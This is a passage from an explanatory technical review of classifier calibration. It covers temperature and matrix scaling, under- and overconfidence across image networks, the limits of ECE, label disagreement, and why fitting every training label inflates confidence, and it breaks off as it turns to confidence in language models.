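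Guo and colleagues say they can't claim causality. Each comparison changes one feature of one kind of network, so it doesn't show how much that feature contributes to the difference between LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet. They suspect that large networks become overconfident because such networks can keep lowering the training loss after they classify nearly every training image correctly. But size can't be the only cause. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, is overconfident even with few parameters and a large dataset.

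### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. If the logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 0.84. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the top probability falls to 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability. The predicted class stays the same either way.

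Practitioners choose the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set. The training set is unsuitable because, if a network classifies all of it correctly, a smaller T always lowers the cross-entropy there. The search takes a fraction of a second because T is the only number to fit.

Guo and colleagues compared this method with more flexible ones. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and offset. Matrix scaling replaces the vector of logits z with Wz + b, so each new logit can depend on all the old ones. This amounts to training a logistic regression on the network's logits (*The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026). The table gives some of the results as ECE in percent.

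| Dataset | Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.02 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | failed to converge |

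Temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, removed over 90% of the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 and left it better calibrated than LeNet. Matrix scaling made both networks' calibration worse on this dataset because it overfitted. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and the validation set had only 5,000 images. Vector scaling learned nearly the same factor for every class, so it was almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks is simple enough for one parameter to correct. They also predicted that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small validation set, even with regularization.

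That prediction was too pessimistic. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) apply temperature scaling first and then fit a full matrix, with penalties that keep it close to plain temperature scaling unless there is enough data to justify a change. They tested the method on logits from similar networks. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the cross-entropy on test images by 0.602 and the regularized matrix lowered it by 0.608, while an unregularized matrix raised it by 35. For LeNet, an older network, temperature scaling lowered it by 0.134 and the regularized matrix by 0.273. The matrix therefore added very little for the ResNet, the most overconfident network, where the single parameter of temperature scaling was nearly enough.

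*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, produced a similar result. Regularized matrix scaling ranked first on average among methods for more than two classes, while matrix scaling without regularization barely improved on temperature scaling. Most of these experiments used data in tables rather than images.

### Better calibration in newer networks

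The 2017 finding did not hold for some of the new kinds of image classifier that had appeared by 2021. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families, including two that use no convolutions: vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, which consists entirely of multilayer perceptrons. On ImageNet, both were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, including the ones Guo and colleagues had tested, and this remained true after temperature scaling.

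Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE, consistent with part of the 2017 finding, but they also made fewer errors. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets pre-trained on large labeled datasets. Changing the size of a BiT model could not close this gap, so size doesn't explain the differences between families.

The amount of pre-training data doesn't explain these differences either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of a 50-layer BiT model pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Longer pre-training made BiT models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters most, mainly because they ruled out other explanations. However, the families also differ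 in how their developers trained them.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) points out that the two studies are hard to compare because architectures, optimizers and benchmark datasets had changed between them. The dataset matters a great deal because the most striking figure from 2017, 16.53%, comes from CIFAR-100, which has few training images per class. Guo and colleagues' ImageNet networks had ECEs of 5.48% and 6.28%, so the improvement on ImageNet was much smaller than a comparison with the CIFAR-100 figure would suggest.

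Minderer and colleagues also asked whether users should prefer the more accurate model or the better calibrated one. In one of their comparisons, the larger of two vision transformers misclassified 11.8% of the images and had an ECE of 1.7%, while the smaller misclassified 19.4% and had an ECE of 1.0%. They assumed that rejecting a low-confidence answer, for example by sending the case to a doctor, has a fixed cost, and that accepting a wrong answer has a higher one. The larger model had the lower total cost for every cost and rejection rate they tried. Differences in calibration between good models can therefore matter less than differences in accuracy, at least for this kind of decision.

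### Underconfidence on ImageNet

Some later networks are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this on ImageNet for the convolutional network ConvNeXt and the transformers EVA and BEiT, which they tested alongside a ResNet and two older transformers. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%. An older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%.

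Hekler and colleagues interpret this as a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration, contrary to Minderer and colleagues' findings. But their study covers only six models, and temperature scaling reverses the ranking of these two, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the vision transformer's to 2.1%. ConvNeXt, the newer network, had confidence that was too low by a fairly uniform factor, which is easy to correct. Most users of such a model could fit a temperature before relying on its probabilities.

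Underconfidence can look like robustness when the test images differ from the training images. Hekler and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, ECE rose for the older networks but fell for the newer ones. Corruption reduces accuracy more than it reduces confidence, so an overconfident network becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one moves closer to calibration.

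The same thing happened with ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected using the original ImageNet procedure. The newer networks' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on the original test images, and the older networks' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

Minderer and colleagues had already seen this pattern in one underconfident family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, and warned against reading it as a general improvement. Such a model is calibrated for a certain amount of corruption and is less well calibrated on clean images. When they removed the underconfidence with temperature scaling, the family's ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other families. Still, the newer networks seem to have some advantage. Hekler and colleagues report that after correction these networks had a lower ECE than the older ones, even on severely altered images.

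Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse on altered images. A temperature fitted on clean images raises an underconfident network's confidence, which leaves no margin when corruption lowers its accuracy. At the two highest severities, scaling increased EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with no correction. It worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, scaling improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because a ResNet misclassified them. Someone who expects unusual inputs should therefore test the correction on such inputs first.

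### Medical images

Results from ImageNet may not apply to smaller and more specialized datasets. Hekler and colleagues adapted pre-trained ResNet, ConvNeXt, vision transformer and BEiT models to four medical tasks, using breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The datasets ranged from 780 to more than 109,000 images.

On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Minderer and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections for the medical images, whereas more flexible methods had done better on ImageNet. Temperature scaling improved calibration on the skin images about as much as it had on ImageNet, but much less on the other three tasks.

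When Hekler and colleagues also corrupted the skin images, the ECE of every network rose along with its error rate. This included ConvNeXt and BEiT, so their unusual behavior on ImageNet-C can't be a fixed property of their architectures.

### Training choices that lower confidence

The best evidence on what makes a network underconfident concerns label smoothing, which trains the network on less certain targets. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 instead of 1 for the labeled class and 0.01 instead of 0 for each other class. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives the labeled class a probability of 0.91. A network that learns to do this will be underconfident on any group of images it nearly always gets right.

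Minderer and colleagues trained copies of one network on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing, and found that more smoothing lowered the network's confidence. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the best calibration, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the test images were. After temperature scaling, the copy trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. They conclude that smoothing only shifts a network's confidence, and recommend training without it and fitting a temperature afterwards. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only strongly underconfident family in their study, was also the only one trained with label smoothing.

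Training on mixed examples could have a similar effect. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Mixup blends two whole images and mixes their labels in the same way. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which mixup substantially improved calibration. If mixup does so by lowering confidence, it could make a network underconfident when it wasn't overconfident to begin with. That would explain the newer results, but none of these studies tests this explanation.

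Large-scale pre-training is a weaker candidate explanation. Hekler and colleagues favor it for the newer networks' behavior on corrupted images because that behavior disappeared after they adapted the networks to skin lesions. But the adaptation changed the images, the number of classes and the training procedure at once. The older vision transformer in their study was also pre-trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, much like the three underconfident networks. In the BiT experiments, 200 times as much pre-training data had no consistent effect on calibration, before or after temperature scaling.

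Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the possible causes. Doing so would require training many large networks that differ in only one respect. A controlled experiment showed that label smoothing lowers confidence, but we do not know how much of the underconfidence of ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT comes from smoothing, mixed examples or something else.

### What ECE can miss

ECE is an estimate, and the choice of bins can make it too high or too low. Wide bins can make it too low because opposite errors within a bin cancel out. Suppose half of the answers in a bin have 82% confidence and 72% accuracy, and the other half have 88% confidence and 98% accuracy. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although confidence is off by 10 points in each half.

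Narrow bins have the opposite problem because each one contains few answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives 10,000 answers, all with confidence close to 70%. If we divide them among 100 bins, each bin's accuracy will differ from 70% by an average of 3.7 points through chance alone, so the measured ECE will be about 3.7% instead of zero. With ten bins, it will be about 1.2%.

The error from narrow bins also depends on the network's accuracy, which can distort comparisons between networks. It is largest when about half of the answers in a bin are right, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. When Minderer and colleagues measured a set of BiT models, the more accurate ones had a lower ECE with one number of bins and a higher ECE with another. But their main conclusions about model families held under many versions of ECE, and Hekler and colleagues found underconfidence whether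 they used 15, 25 or 50 bins.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that a network is useful. On CIFAR-10, a program that ignores the image and gives every class a probability of 10% will be right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Berta and colleagues make this point about corrections in general, since the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace its outputs with the overall frequency of each class.

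The Brier score avoids this problem. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. It then averages these sums over all images. The program that ignores the image has a Brier score of 0.90. A network that is right 90% of the time, always has a confidence of 95%, and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other classes has a worse ECE, at 5%, but a much better Brier score of 0.19.

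The Brier score and cross-entropy each combine calibration error with refinement error, the loss that remains after correcting the confidence as well as possible. A correction that uses only the network's outputs can't reduce refinement error, because it adds no information about the image. So if it lowers the Brier score, it has improved calibration, and Berta and colleagues therefore rank corrections by how much they lower that score. In their benchmark, methods that replace each confidence with the average accuracy of its bin scored well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

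The usual form of ECE also covers only the class with the highest probability. Suppose a network gives certain skin lesions a 70% probability of being harmless, and is right about them 70% of the time. It can still be badly wrong about how the other 30% divides between a minor condition and a cancer. Lane, whose review describes 82 measures of calibration, distinguishes this top-class calibration from two stricter kinds. One requires the probabilities for each class to be correct separately, and the other requires the whole set of probabilities to be correct at once.

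### Labels on which people disagree

All of these measures compare a network's predictions with labels, but some images have no single correct label. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human judgments for each CIFAR-10 test image, and for some of the blurrier images the votes are split between cat, dog and bird. Researchers usually keep only the most popular answer as the label. If 70% of people see a cat and 30% a dog, a network that is 100% confident in "cat" appears perfectly right.

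Tao and colleagues show that fitting a temperature to majority labels can worsen calibration. In their small artificial example, annotators always agree on two groups of points and split 70 to 30 on a third. For a network trained on the majority labels, temperature scaling reduced the ECE measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. But it raised the ECE measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. Because the majority label never varies within the third group, the fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised the network's confidence even though 30% of annotators disagreed with that group's label.

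On CIFAR-10H, temperature scaling only slightly reduced the calibration error measured against individual annotators. A 50-layer ResNet had an ECE of 4.97% without correction and 4.29% after the usual temperature scaling. When Tao and colleagues instead fitted the temperature to the full range of human answers, the ECE fell to 1.51%. The fitted temperature rose from 2.03 to 3.18, so the usual method had left the network overconfident. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better than temperature scaling, which suggests that the labels were the limiting factor.

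The remedy doesn't require many annotations, since a single randomly chosen human answer per image worked as well as all 51. When only majority labels exist, Tao and colleagues smooth them by the average probability the network assigns to the other classes, then fit the temperature. This reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.57%. Across their eight combinations of network and dataset, the method reduced ECE by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, so it is less dependable than using human answers.

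The problem looks smaller when we measure it with the Brier score. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found that fitting the temperature to human answers instead of single labels improved the scores of three ResNets on CIFAR-10H by only 0.002 to 0.003. Similarly, the Brier score of Tao and colleagues' ResNet improved only from 0.112 to 0.110, while its ECE fell by almost two thirds. People agree about most CIFAR-10 images, so the better temperature makes the confidence more accurate on average but barely changes the overall quality of the predictions.

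Disagreement matters more for some language tasks. Dogah also tested small text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples on which people often disagree. Their Brier scores improved by 0.045 to 0.134. The classifiers that improved most were right only about half the time. Part of the difference may arise because Dogah fitted the ordinary temperature on a separate validation set, whose examples may have been less ambiguous.

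## How fitting every training label produces overconfidence

The findings about random labels and the order of learning suggest how a network becomes overconfident. It first learns the patterns that many training examples share, and then memorizes the labels that those patterns don't predict. Once it has fitted every label, the training loss can approach zero only if the logits keep growing. This makes the network more confident on new examples too, even though it still gets some of them wrong. Temperature scaling corrects the network's confidence after training.

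### Why memorizing wrong labels raises confidence

Take a problem with two classes in which 20% of the labels are wrong at random, in the test set as well as the training set. Suppose a network has learned the shared patterns and picks the true class for every image, but can't tell which labels are wrong. If it gives every answer the same confidence p, its average loss is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

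which is lowest at p = 0.8. At that point, each correct label pushes the logit of the true class up by 0.2, and each wrong label pushes it down by 0.8. Among 100 images, the 80 upward pushes and the 20 downward pushes both add up to 16, so they cancel. The network is calibrated, because 80% of the labels match its answers.

Wrong labels limit the network's confidence only while it treats mislabeled images like all the others. Once it memorizes the mislabeled images, it changes its answers for those images alone, and their labels no longer lower its confidence in the rest. Training on the correct labels keeps raising that confidence, by less and less as it approaches 1, but never by zero.

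Suppose the confidence rises in this way from 0.80 to 0.99 while the predicted classes on test images stay the same. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the test loss rises from 0.50 to 0.93 and the ECE from zero to 0.19. The difference between the two logits grows from 1.39 to 4.60, so dividing the logits by a temperature of 3.3 returns the confidence to 0.80 and the loss to 0.50.

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) proves that in the limiting case, where a network minimizes the loss on each noisy label separately, its confidence becomes 1 everywhere and its ECE equals its error rate, which would be 20% here. The theorem also covers a loss that accounts for the known share of wrong labels. In the example, such a loss would convert a predicted probability q into 0.2 + 0.6q before comparing it with the label. This value is still highest at q = 1, so memorizing the label still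 minimizes the loss.

### Why the loss has no finite minimum

The logits grow in any classifier that fits all its labels, with or without deliberate noise. For an example with label y, cross-entropy is

log(1 + Σₖ exp(zₖ − z_y))

where the sum runs over the other classes. If the network has fitted the label, every difference zₖ − z_y is negative. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles all the logits, which makes each difference more negative and lowers the loss. If the network has fitted every label, this works for all training examples at once, so whatever the weights are, larger ones would give a lower loss. Squared error is different. As Zhao notes, linear regression has exact solutions with finite weights.

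*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out how fast the weights grow in a linear classifier that can fit all its labels. The simplest case has a single weight w and the loss exp(−w), which behaves like cross-entropy when w is large. With small steps, the weight grows at a rate of exp(−w). If it starts at zero, it reaches log(1 + t) after time t, and the loss is 1/(1 + t). The weight is 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000, so it keeps growing long after the loss is tiny.

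For a whole dataset with two classes, they prove that

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favor of its label. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. These examples determine the direction because the loss falls exponentially with the score. An example with a score of 10 pulls on the weights 22,000 times as hard as one with a score of 20.

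The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weights, but the loss also depends on their length. The direction can keep improving after the training error has reached zero. If the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows as the weights grow, and the total validation loss eventually grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Validation loss can therefore rise while validation error falls.

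Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization:

| Epoch | Length of last layer's weights | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
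| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

If nearly all of the final validation loss comes from the 8.9% of images the network misclassifies, the average loss on those images is about 13, so the network typically gives their true class a probability of around two in a million.

Guo and colleagues had already seen error and loss diverge in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 250, test error and test loss both fell immediately. Over the remaining epochs, the loss rose while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the gain in accuracy came with worse probabilities, so the overfitting appeared in the probabilities and not in the error rate.

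Nobody had added wrong labels to this dataset, but a network with 27% test error can't predict many of the labels from the patterns it has learned. Once the network fits such labels in the training set anyway, they no longer limit its confidence, just like the wrong labels in the example.

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies to a deep network only under narrow conditions, for instance if training adjusts a single layer and the ReLUs have stopped switching on and off. Preventing weights from growing gives better evidence that their growth causes overconfidence in deep networks. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) tests a method that removes the part of each training step that points along the current weights, because that part mainly changes their length. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, the method was as accurate as SGD but had less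 overconfidence and a lower test loss. A simplified version provably ends at points where the loss could fall further only by raising confidence, not by improving the decision boundary.

Weight decay also limits the growth, because its penalty gives the total loss a minimum at finite weights. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that more weight decay improved calibration.

### When memorized noise reaches the test predictions

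In the example, memorizing the wrong labels did not change the predicted classes of test images, but real networks often reproduce label noise in their test predictions. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabeled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, then changed the label of 30% of the training cats to "object", which made only 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a wide ResNet until it fitted every label. It then classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and most of the other animals correctly, although no training image was labeled as a cat.

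Because 70% of the cats are labeled "animal", that is the best prediction for a cat. The network instead behaved as if it drew each answer at random with the probabilities found in the training labels. In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled images from one CIFAR-10 class as another, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. The share of the network's answers that changed rose roughly in proportion to this probability, whereas the best classifier would switch its answer abruptly when the probability passed one half.

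Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that a network which fits all its training labels reproduces their proportions in its test predictions, within any group of images it could learn to recognize. When some cats were mislabeled in training, MLPs, which can't reliably tell cats from dogs, didn't confine the resulting errors to cats. A ResNet whose training was stopped early didn't reproduce the label noise, because it hadn't fitted that noise. As a single network trained, the noise in its test predictions increased in step with the noise it had fitted. They can prove the conjecture for the nearest-neighbor rule, but don't know exactly which networks and datasets it holds for.

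In the two-class example, a network of this kind picks the true class for 80% of the test images and the wrong class for 20%. Its answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. At 0.99 confidence, its ECE is 0.31 and its test loss is 1.48. The best temperature is now 6.1, which lowers the confidence to 0.68 but the loss only to 0.63, because changing the temperature doesn't correct wrong answers.

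Larger networks may be less affected. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) finds that test performance eventually gets worse in small or shallow networks as they memorize wrong labels. In large convolutional and residual networks, this decline is almost absent, even when many labels are wrong, and test performance is best after the network has memorized everything. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Nakkiran and Bansal, who also used a large residual network. The disagreement matters less for overconfidence, because the ECE in the example reaches 0.19 even if the noise doesn't affect the test predictions.

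### Why averaging several networks helps

Suppose we train many networks like the last one, each on its own training set with its own random errors. For any test image, about 80% of them give the true class a probability of 0.99, and the other 20% give it 0.01. The average is 0.794, very close to the 80% of labels that match the true class, so the averaged prediction is no longer overconfident. It also picks the true class for every image, so its accuracy on the noisy labels returns to 80% and its loss to 0.50.

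Averaging the predictions of just five networks lowers the ECE from 31% to about 8%. The average prediction picks the true class for 94% of the images and matches 77% of the labels, with an average confidence of 81%. It is still overconfident when all five networks agree, and it is underconfident when they split three to two.

This calculation assumes that the networks' errors on each image are independent and occur in the right proportion. Nakkiran and Bansal have only preliminary evidence for the proportion on individual images, but they found that ensembles (groups of models that vote or average their predictions) came much closer to the best possible classifier than their members did, especially with noisy labels. They measured only predicted classes, not confidence, but *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) lists averaging over models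 among the methods that generally reduce overconfidence.

In practice, the networks in an ensemble usually share one training set, including its wrong labels. In some of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, training networks from different starting weights had a similar effect to training them on separate sets. Attri and Guth's results make this plausible, since their networks memorized identical random labels and still disagreed on test images. Averaging can't remove errors that all the networks share, such as a consistent mistake by the annotators.

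### Calibration on training data and on test data

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* treats calibration the way learning theory treats error, by comparing training data with test data:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The paper makes two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy: training ECE stays close to zero throughout training, even while the network gets many training examples wrong, and the gap between test and training ECE is no larger than the gap between test and training error. If both claims hold, a network with a small generalization gap is well calibrated on test data.

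A short calculation shows why the second claim often holds, though it is not a theorem. If a network is calibrated on its training data, its average confidence on that data equals its training accuracy. Suppose its average confidence is no higher on test data, where it is overconfident at every confidence level. Its test ECE is then its average test confidence minus its test accuracy, which can't exceed training accuracy minus test accuracy. In the two-class example without noise in the test predictions, the gap in ECE is 18 points and the gap in error is 20.

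One of the paper's experiments follows a small vision transformer as it learns to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 computer-generated images:

- **After 608 steps,** the test error was still high, but the network was well calibrated.
- **After 992 steps,** the test error had fallen, but most answers had a confidence of at least 0.9 and overconfidence had begun.
- **After 4,032 steps,** the training error and training ECE were close to zero, and the test ECE had risen almost to the level of the test error.

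A second network with the same architecture received new images in every epoch, so it couldn't memorize them, and its test ECE stayed at or below about 5%. This comparison supports the explanation well because the architecture didn't change while the supply of new data did.

The bound held in experiments on several convolutional and non-convolutional architectures, all trained without data augmentation, but the paper acknowledges that neither claim is always true. The bound also works in only one direction, so a network can have a large generalization gap and still be well calibrated, for example after temperature scaling.

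### What early stopping can guarantee

If overconfidence develops late in training, stopping earlier should prevent it. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove this for a linear classifier with two classes under four main assumptions:

- The inputs have a Gaussian distribution.
- The labels are random, with probabilities given by a logistic model with true weights w*.
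- The labels contain a constant amount of noise, so even w* misclassifies a fixed share of examples.
- The inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, so the classifier can fit every label.

Calibration error here is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities for each input, averaged over inputs. This measure is stricter than ECE, which lets errors on different inputs cancel if the classifier gives those inputs the same confidence.

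With a well-chosen stopping time, the calibration error approaches zero as the number of examples grows, and the test loss approaches the lowest possible value. In the proof, training stops when the training loss has fallen to about that of the true weights, or of their most important components. In the two-class example, this would mean stopping at a training loss of about 0.50, because a lower loss is possible only by fitting noise. The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but doesn't give a way to find it, because nobody knows the true weights in practice.

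If training continues to convergence, the calibration error stays above a positive constant and the test loss grows without limit. The proof relies only on the weight vector's length going to infinity and its direction converging. The predicted probabilities then approach 0 or 1 for nearly every input, while the true probabilities lie between those values.

Training to convergence can also harm accuracy. For one class of these problems, Wu and colleagues prove that the error rate of any classifier that fits all the labels exceeds the best possible error rate by at least a constant divided by √log n, where n is the number of examples. Increasing n from 1,000 to a trillion only halves this lower bound. An early-stopped classifier needs far fewer examples to halve its excess error. This result doesn't conflict with proofs of benign overfitting in other linear problems, because those proofs make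 different assumptions.

Early stopping is closely related to weight decay here. For every stopping time, some strength of weight decay gives weights that point within 45 degrees of the early-stopped weights. The early-stopped weights are between about 0.6 and 3.4 times as long as the weights from weight decay. Either method can therefore keep the weights from growing without limit.

### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

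Stopping training as soon as the test loss rises can leave a network less accurate than it would be after more training. In the table from Soudry and colleagues, the validation loss is lowest at epoch 50, when the validation error is 12.4%, but the error later falls to 8.9%. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) resolve this conflict between loss and accuracy by splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error.

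They write refinement error as a minimum over all possible corrections:

refinement error = min over g of the loss of g(f(x))

where f is the network and g is any function of its predicted probabilities. Calibration error is the rest of the loss. For the two-class example, the split is as follows.

| Network | Test loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before memorizing, confidence 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
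| Confidence 0.99, no noise in test predictions | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Confidence 0.99, noise in test predictions | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Average of many networks like the previous one | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Berta and colleagues tracked both parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and neither was at its minimum when the total loss was lowest. Refinement error was still falling when the total loss had begun to rise. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a temperature on the validation set after every epoch, keeping the network from the epoch with the lowest loss after this correction, and applying temperature scaling to it.

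They tested the rule with two kinds of ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, with ten runs for each combination. Stopping at the lowest ordinary loss and then fitting a temperature was much better than using no temperature, and stopping at the lowest corrected loss was better still. Stopping at the highest validation accuracy gave less consistent results. On tabular data, the rule helped on most of the 65 larger datasets, but the results on small or easy datasets were unclear.

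They show in a simple case why the two minima need not coincide. Suppose each of two classes has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and a linear classifier separates them. The direction of the classifier's weights determines what they call its expertise, a, and its error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −a/2. The length of the weights, suitably scaled, determines its confidence. The classifier is calibrated exactly when this scaled length equals a, but nothing in training forces them to be equal. For example, a classifier with an expertise of 2 gets 16% of its answers wrong. If its weights have grown to a scaled length of 6, it is overconfident, and a temperature of 3 makes it perfectly calibrated.

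Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error, not the loss, while Wu and colleagues prove that early stopping helps. Both can be right because the effect of training longer depends on label noise. With mostly clean labels, the direction of the weights may keep improving late in training, and temperature scaling can correct their length afterwards. When fitting noisy labels makes the direction worse, no temperature can correct it, so training should stop earlier. The validation loss after temperature scaling can distinguish the two cases, provided the validation set is large enough to measure it well.

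### Overconfidence without fitting every label

Bai and colleagues show that a classifier can be overconfident even if it can't fit all its labels. They study logistic regression with d weights and n examples, where n is much larger than d. The labels come from a logistic model, so there is no mismatch between model and data. They prove that the classifier is still overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and lets d and n grow together. If d stays fixed while n grows, the classifier is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident.

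In simulations with 100 weights, the classifier was overconfident with 400 examples and still slightly so with 10,000. Bai and colleagues also trained logistic regression on 25,000 images from the first five CIFAR-10 classes. So that a linear model could be correct, they replaced the true labels with random ones drawn from a fitted logistic model. The classifier trained on these random labels was overconfident, and the one trained on the true labels was too, though less so.

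In their formula, overconfidence depends on the length of the learned weights and the angle between the learned and true weights. If the learned weights point slightly in the wrong direction, part of each score is irrelevant to the label, so the true probability is usually closer to one half than the predicted probability. Longer weights add to the error. Both the wrong direction and the extra length result from fitting some of the noise in the training labels, which even a small model does to a limited extent. Fitting every label is therefore an extreme case of this problem, and a model can be overconfident without doing so.

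The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how overconfident a network is. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analyze a network whose first layer stays random while training adjusts the second. When the regularization is optimally tuned, the network's calibration error follows a curve like double descent as the network grows, so adding parameters doesn't always make calibration worse.

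Overconfidence can have a different cause on inputs far from the training data. Lane cites Munir and colleagues, who attribute it largely to ReLUs and similar activation functions. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, so the differences between its logits usually keep growing as an input moves further away in one direction. The network's confidence can then approach 1 for an input that resembles nothing in the training set.

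The theory of Bai and colleagues can't explain underconfident ImageNet networks like ConvNeXt, whose average confidence is about nine points too low. The theory allows underconfidence only in special cases. To produce it, Bai and colleagues had to design an unusual function for turning scores into probabilities, and even then it appeared only at confidence levels between 0.50 and 0.51.

Changing the training targets can limit overconfidence, because the loss then stops falling once the differences between logits are large enough. For example, with ten classes and label smoothing of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the labeled class's logit is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, above each of the others. A larger difference raises the loss.

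*LiST* (2026) limits how quickly a network's logits can change as its input changes. A tight limit keeps the logits small and makes the network underconfident, while a loose one has no effect and leaves the network as overconfident as ordinary training does. On the datasets tested, ECE had a single minimum between these extremes. These results support the view that a network's confidence depends on how large its logits grow during training, but they don't explain why the logits stayed small in ConvNeXt and the other underconfident networks.

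## Confidence in language models before and after post-training

The image classifiers in the earlier sections became overconfident because training continued after they had fitted their labels. A base language model, which has learned only to predict text, is often well calibrated. Most of the overconfidence in language models appears during post-training, the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant. How large the change looks depends on how we define the model's confidence.

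### Four meanings of confidence

Suppose we ask a language model for the capital of Australia. Researchers use at least four numbers as its confidence in the answer:

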